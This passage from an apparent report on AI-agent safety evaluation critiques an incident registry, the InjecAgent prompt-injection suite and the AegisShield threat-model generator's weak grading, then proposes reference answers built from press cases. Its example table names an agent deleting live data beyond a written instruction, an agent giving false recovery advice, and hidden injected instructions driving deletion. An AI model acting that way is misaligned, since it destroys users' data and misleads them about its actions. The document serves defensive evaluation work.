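To build a realistic test, an engineer needs to know which safeguards were in place and what the agent could reach. For 390 of the registry's 487 records (80 per cent), the sources do not establish how the safeguards performed. The field for the tools' level of access is "unknown" in every record. The engineer can take the trigger and the consequence from the registry, but usually has to make up the permissions and defences. The resulting test is only inspired by the incident, so an agent that passes it might still have failed in the original system.

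The labels also warrant some caution. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so Kumar and colleagues report no agreement score. They marked 113 records as debatable on whether the agent had acted at all.

The compilers disclose that their employer, Anaconda, sells products for agent security. Such a company benefits when existing tests appear to have gaps. A planned process for handling corrections independently of Anaconda was not yet running at the time of the study. Still, readers can easily check the main criticism of InjecAgent without trusting anyone's labels, because every test in the suite contains an attacker's instruction. The claim that 92 failures involved no adversary depends more on the compilers' decisions.

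### Grading a machine-written threat model

The tests so far examine an AI system or its filters. To evaluate its threat model as well, a team needs a reference list of threats that experts have already found in the same system.

Grofsky (2025) used such answers to evaluate AegisShield, a program that writes threat models with GPT-4o. The user describes a system and its technology, and the program returns three threats for each of the six STRIDE categories. It also draws on public lists of known vulnerabilities and recent attacks.

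For the evaluation, Grofsky searched for published case studies that described a system in detail and included a STRIDE threat model of it. He found 15, on subjects such as vehicle entertainment systems, healthcare and connected energy devices. Together they contained 243 threats written by experts. He ran AegisShield 30 times on each case, and each run produced 18 threats, for a total of 8,100.

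A program then scored how similar in meaning each expert threat was to the generated threats in the same STRIDE category, much as Farsight compares prompts with incident reports. A score of 1 means the program measured no difference in meaning. Grofsky counted 0.7 or more as a match.

The average score across 21,870 comparisons was 0.51, and only 1,594 comparisons, or 7 per cent, reached 0.7. AegisShield still met the target in 14 of the 15 cases because a run passed if it contained at least one match, and a case passed if significantly more than half of its runs passed.

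This is a very low standard. In a case with 13 expert threats, a run could miss 12 of them and still pass. The program compares each expert threat with three generated ones, making 39 comparisons per run. If matches occurred at random at the average rate of 7.3 per cent, about 95 per cent of these runs would contain at least one. The evaluation shows that AegisShield often writes something resembling an expert's threat, but not that it finds most of the threats an expert would.

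Failures described in similar words can also need different fixes. "The agent deletes live data with credentials it already has" and "an attacker deletes live data with stolen credentials" share most of their words, but the first requires a limit on the agent's access, while better password protection might prevent the second. A program that measures similarity could easily accept one as a match for the other.

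The scores also depend on the measuring program. Grofsky tried several and found that one missed obvious matches, while another gave high scores to threats that had little in common. He chose the one whose results he judged most sensible, although its developers had already deprecated it. Having people judge a sample of the pairs as well would have shown how far to trust the 0.7 threshold.

### Why news stories come without an answer key

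Grofsky could grade AegisShield only because someone had already described each system and listed its threats in a paper. The descriptions still had gaps. He scored them from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, and they averaged 4.7 for the general description of the system but only 1.7 for technical details such as databases and programming languages. Where a paper did not name the industry or the applicable laws, he inferred them.

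A press report usually covers one failure, and often only its visible result, without a full description of the system or a list of threats. Suppose a team writes down 12 threats to a chatbot like Air Canada's, including a conflict between the chatbot and the website. A grader can confirm that threat from the tribunal's decision, but can't mark the other 11 right or wrong without public information about how the chatbot worked, and marking them wrong anyway would penalize the team for being thorough.

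Hindsight is another difficulty, because someone who knows that an agent deleted a database will write a description that draws attention to the database. For the exercise to be fair, the description has to present the system as it appeared before the failure, including the harmless parts.

### How to build a reference answer

The work described here offers no established procedure for turning a case reported in the press into a graded exercise, but the methods already discussed suggest one.

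An editor would start with a case that has unusually good sources, such as the Replit deletion or EchoLeak, and write a description of the system that leaves out the failure and the product's name. Where the sources leave a gap, the editor would choose a plausible detail and keep a private note that it is invented. For an exercise based on Air Canada, the editor would choose one of the three possible designs. The answer would then be correct for the exercise even if the airline used a different design.

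Next, several experts would separately write threat models without knowing which case inspired the description. They would combine their lists, discuss the differences and record which threats only one of them found. If they all missed the real failure, the editor would add it, and it would be useful to know that they missed it.

Each entry should state the component, the trigger, the missing control and the consequence, along with the kind of evidence behind it. Part of the answer for a Replit-like system might look like this:

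| Threat | What a correct answer must include | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes live data | Its credentials reach the data, only a written instruction forbids the change, and no attacker is necessary | Happened |
| User abandons a possible recovery | The agent gives false advice, and the user trusts it without checking the platform | Nearly happened |
| Hidden instruction makes the agent delete data | Text from outsiders reaches the agent, which has the same access | Experts' judgement; similar attacks demonstrated elsewhere |
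| Agent deletes the backups too | The agent has permission to delete checkpoints | Depends on a detail the editor invented |

Two graders who don't know who wrote an answer would compare it with these requirements, and should accept different wording. They would also need a rule for valid threats that the experts missed. Suppose the reference answer has eight threats and a team submits ten. Five match, one is new but valid, and four do not apply to the system. The graders would add the new threat to the reference answer, so the team would have found six of nine threats, and six of its ten suggestions would be useful. AegisShield's test did not measure the share of threats found or the share of suggestions that were useful.

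Language models are hard to grade on famous cases because their training data may include accounts of those cases. A model could recognise the Replit incident from the description and repeat the published lesson without analysing the system. Removing the company's name may not prevent this.

The editor can check whether a model is matching a known story by changing one condition in a second version of the test. In the hypothetical city library, the coding agent now works on a copy of the database and has no password for the live one. If the model still lists direct deletion of live data, its answer is probably based on the story rather than the permissions. If it drops that threat and lists the program that publishes the agent's changes, it has found a route that the press reports about Replit would not have supplied.
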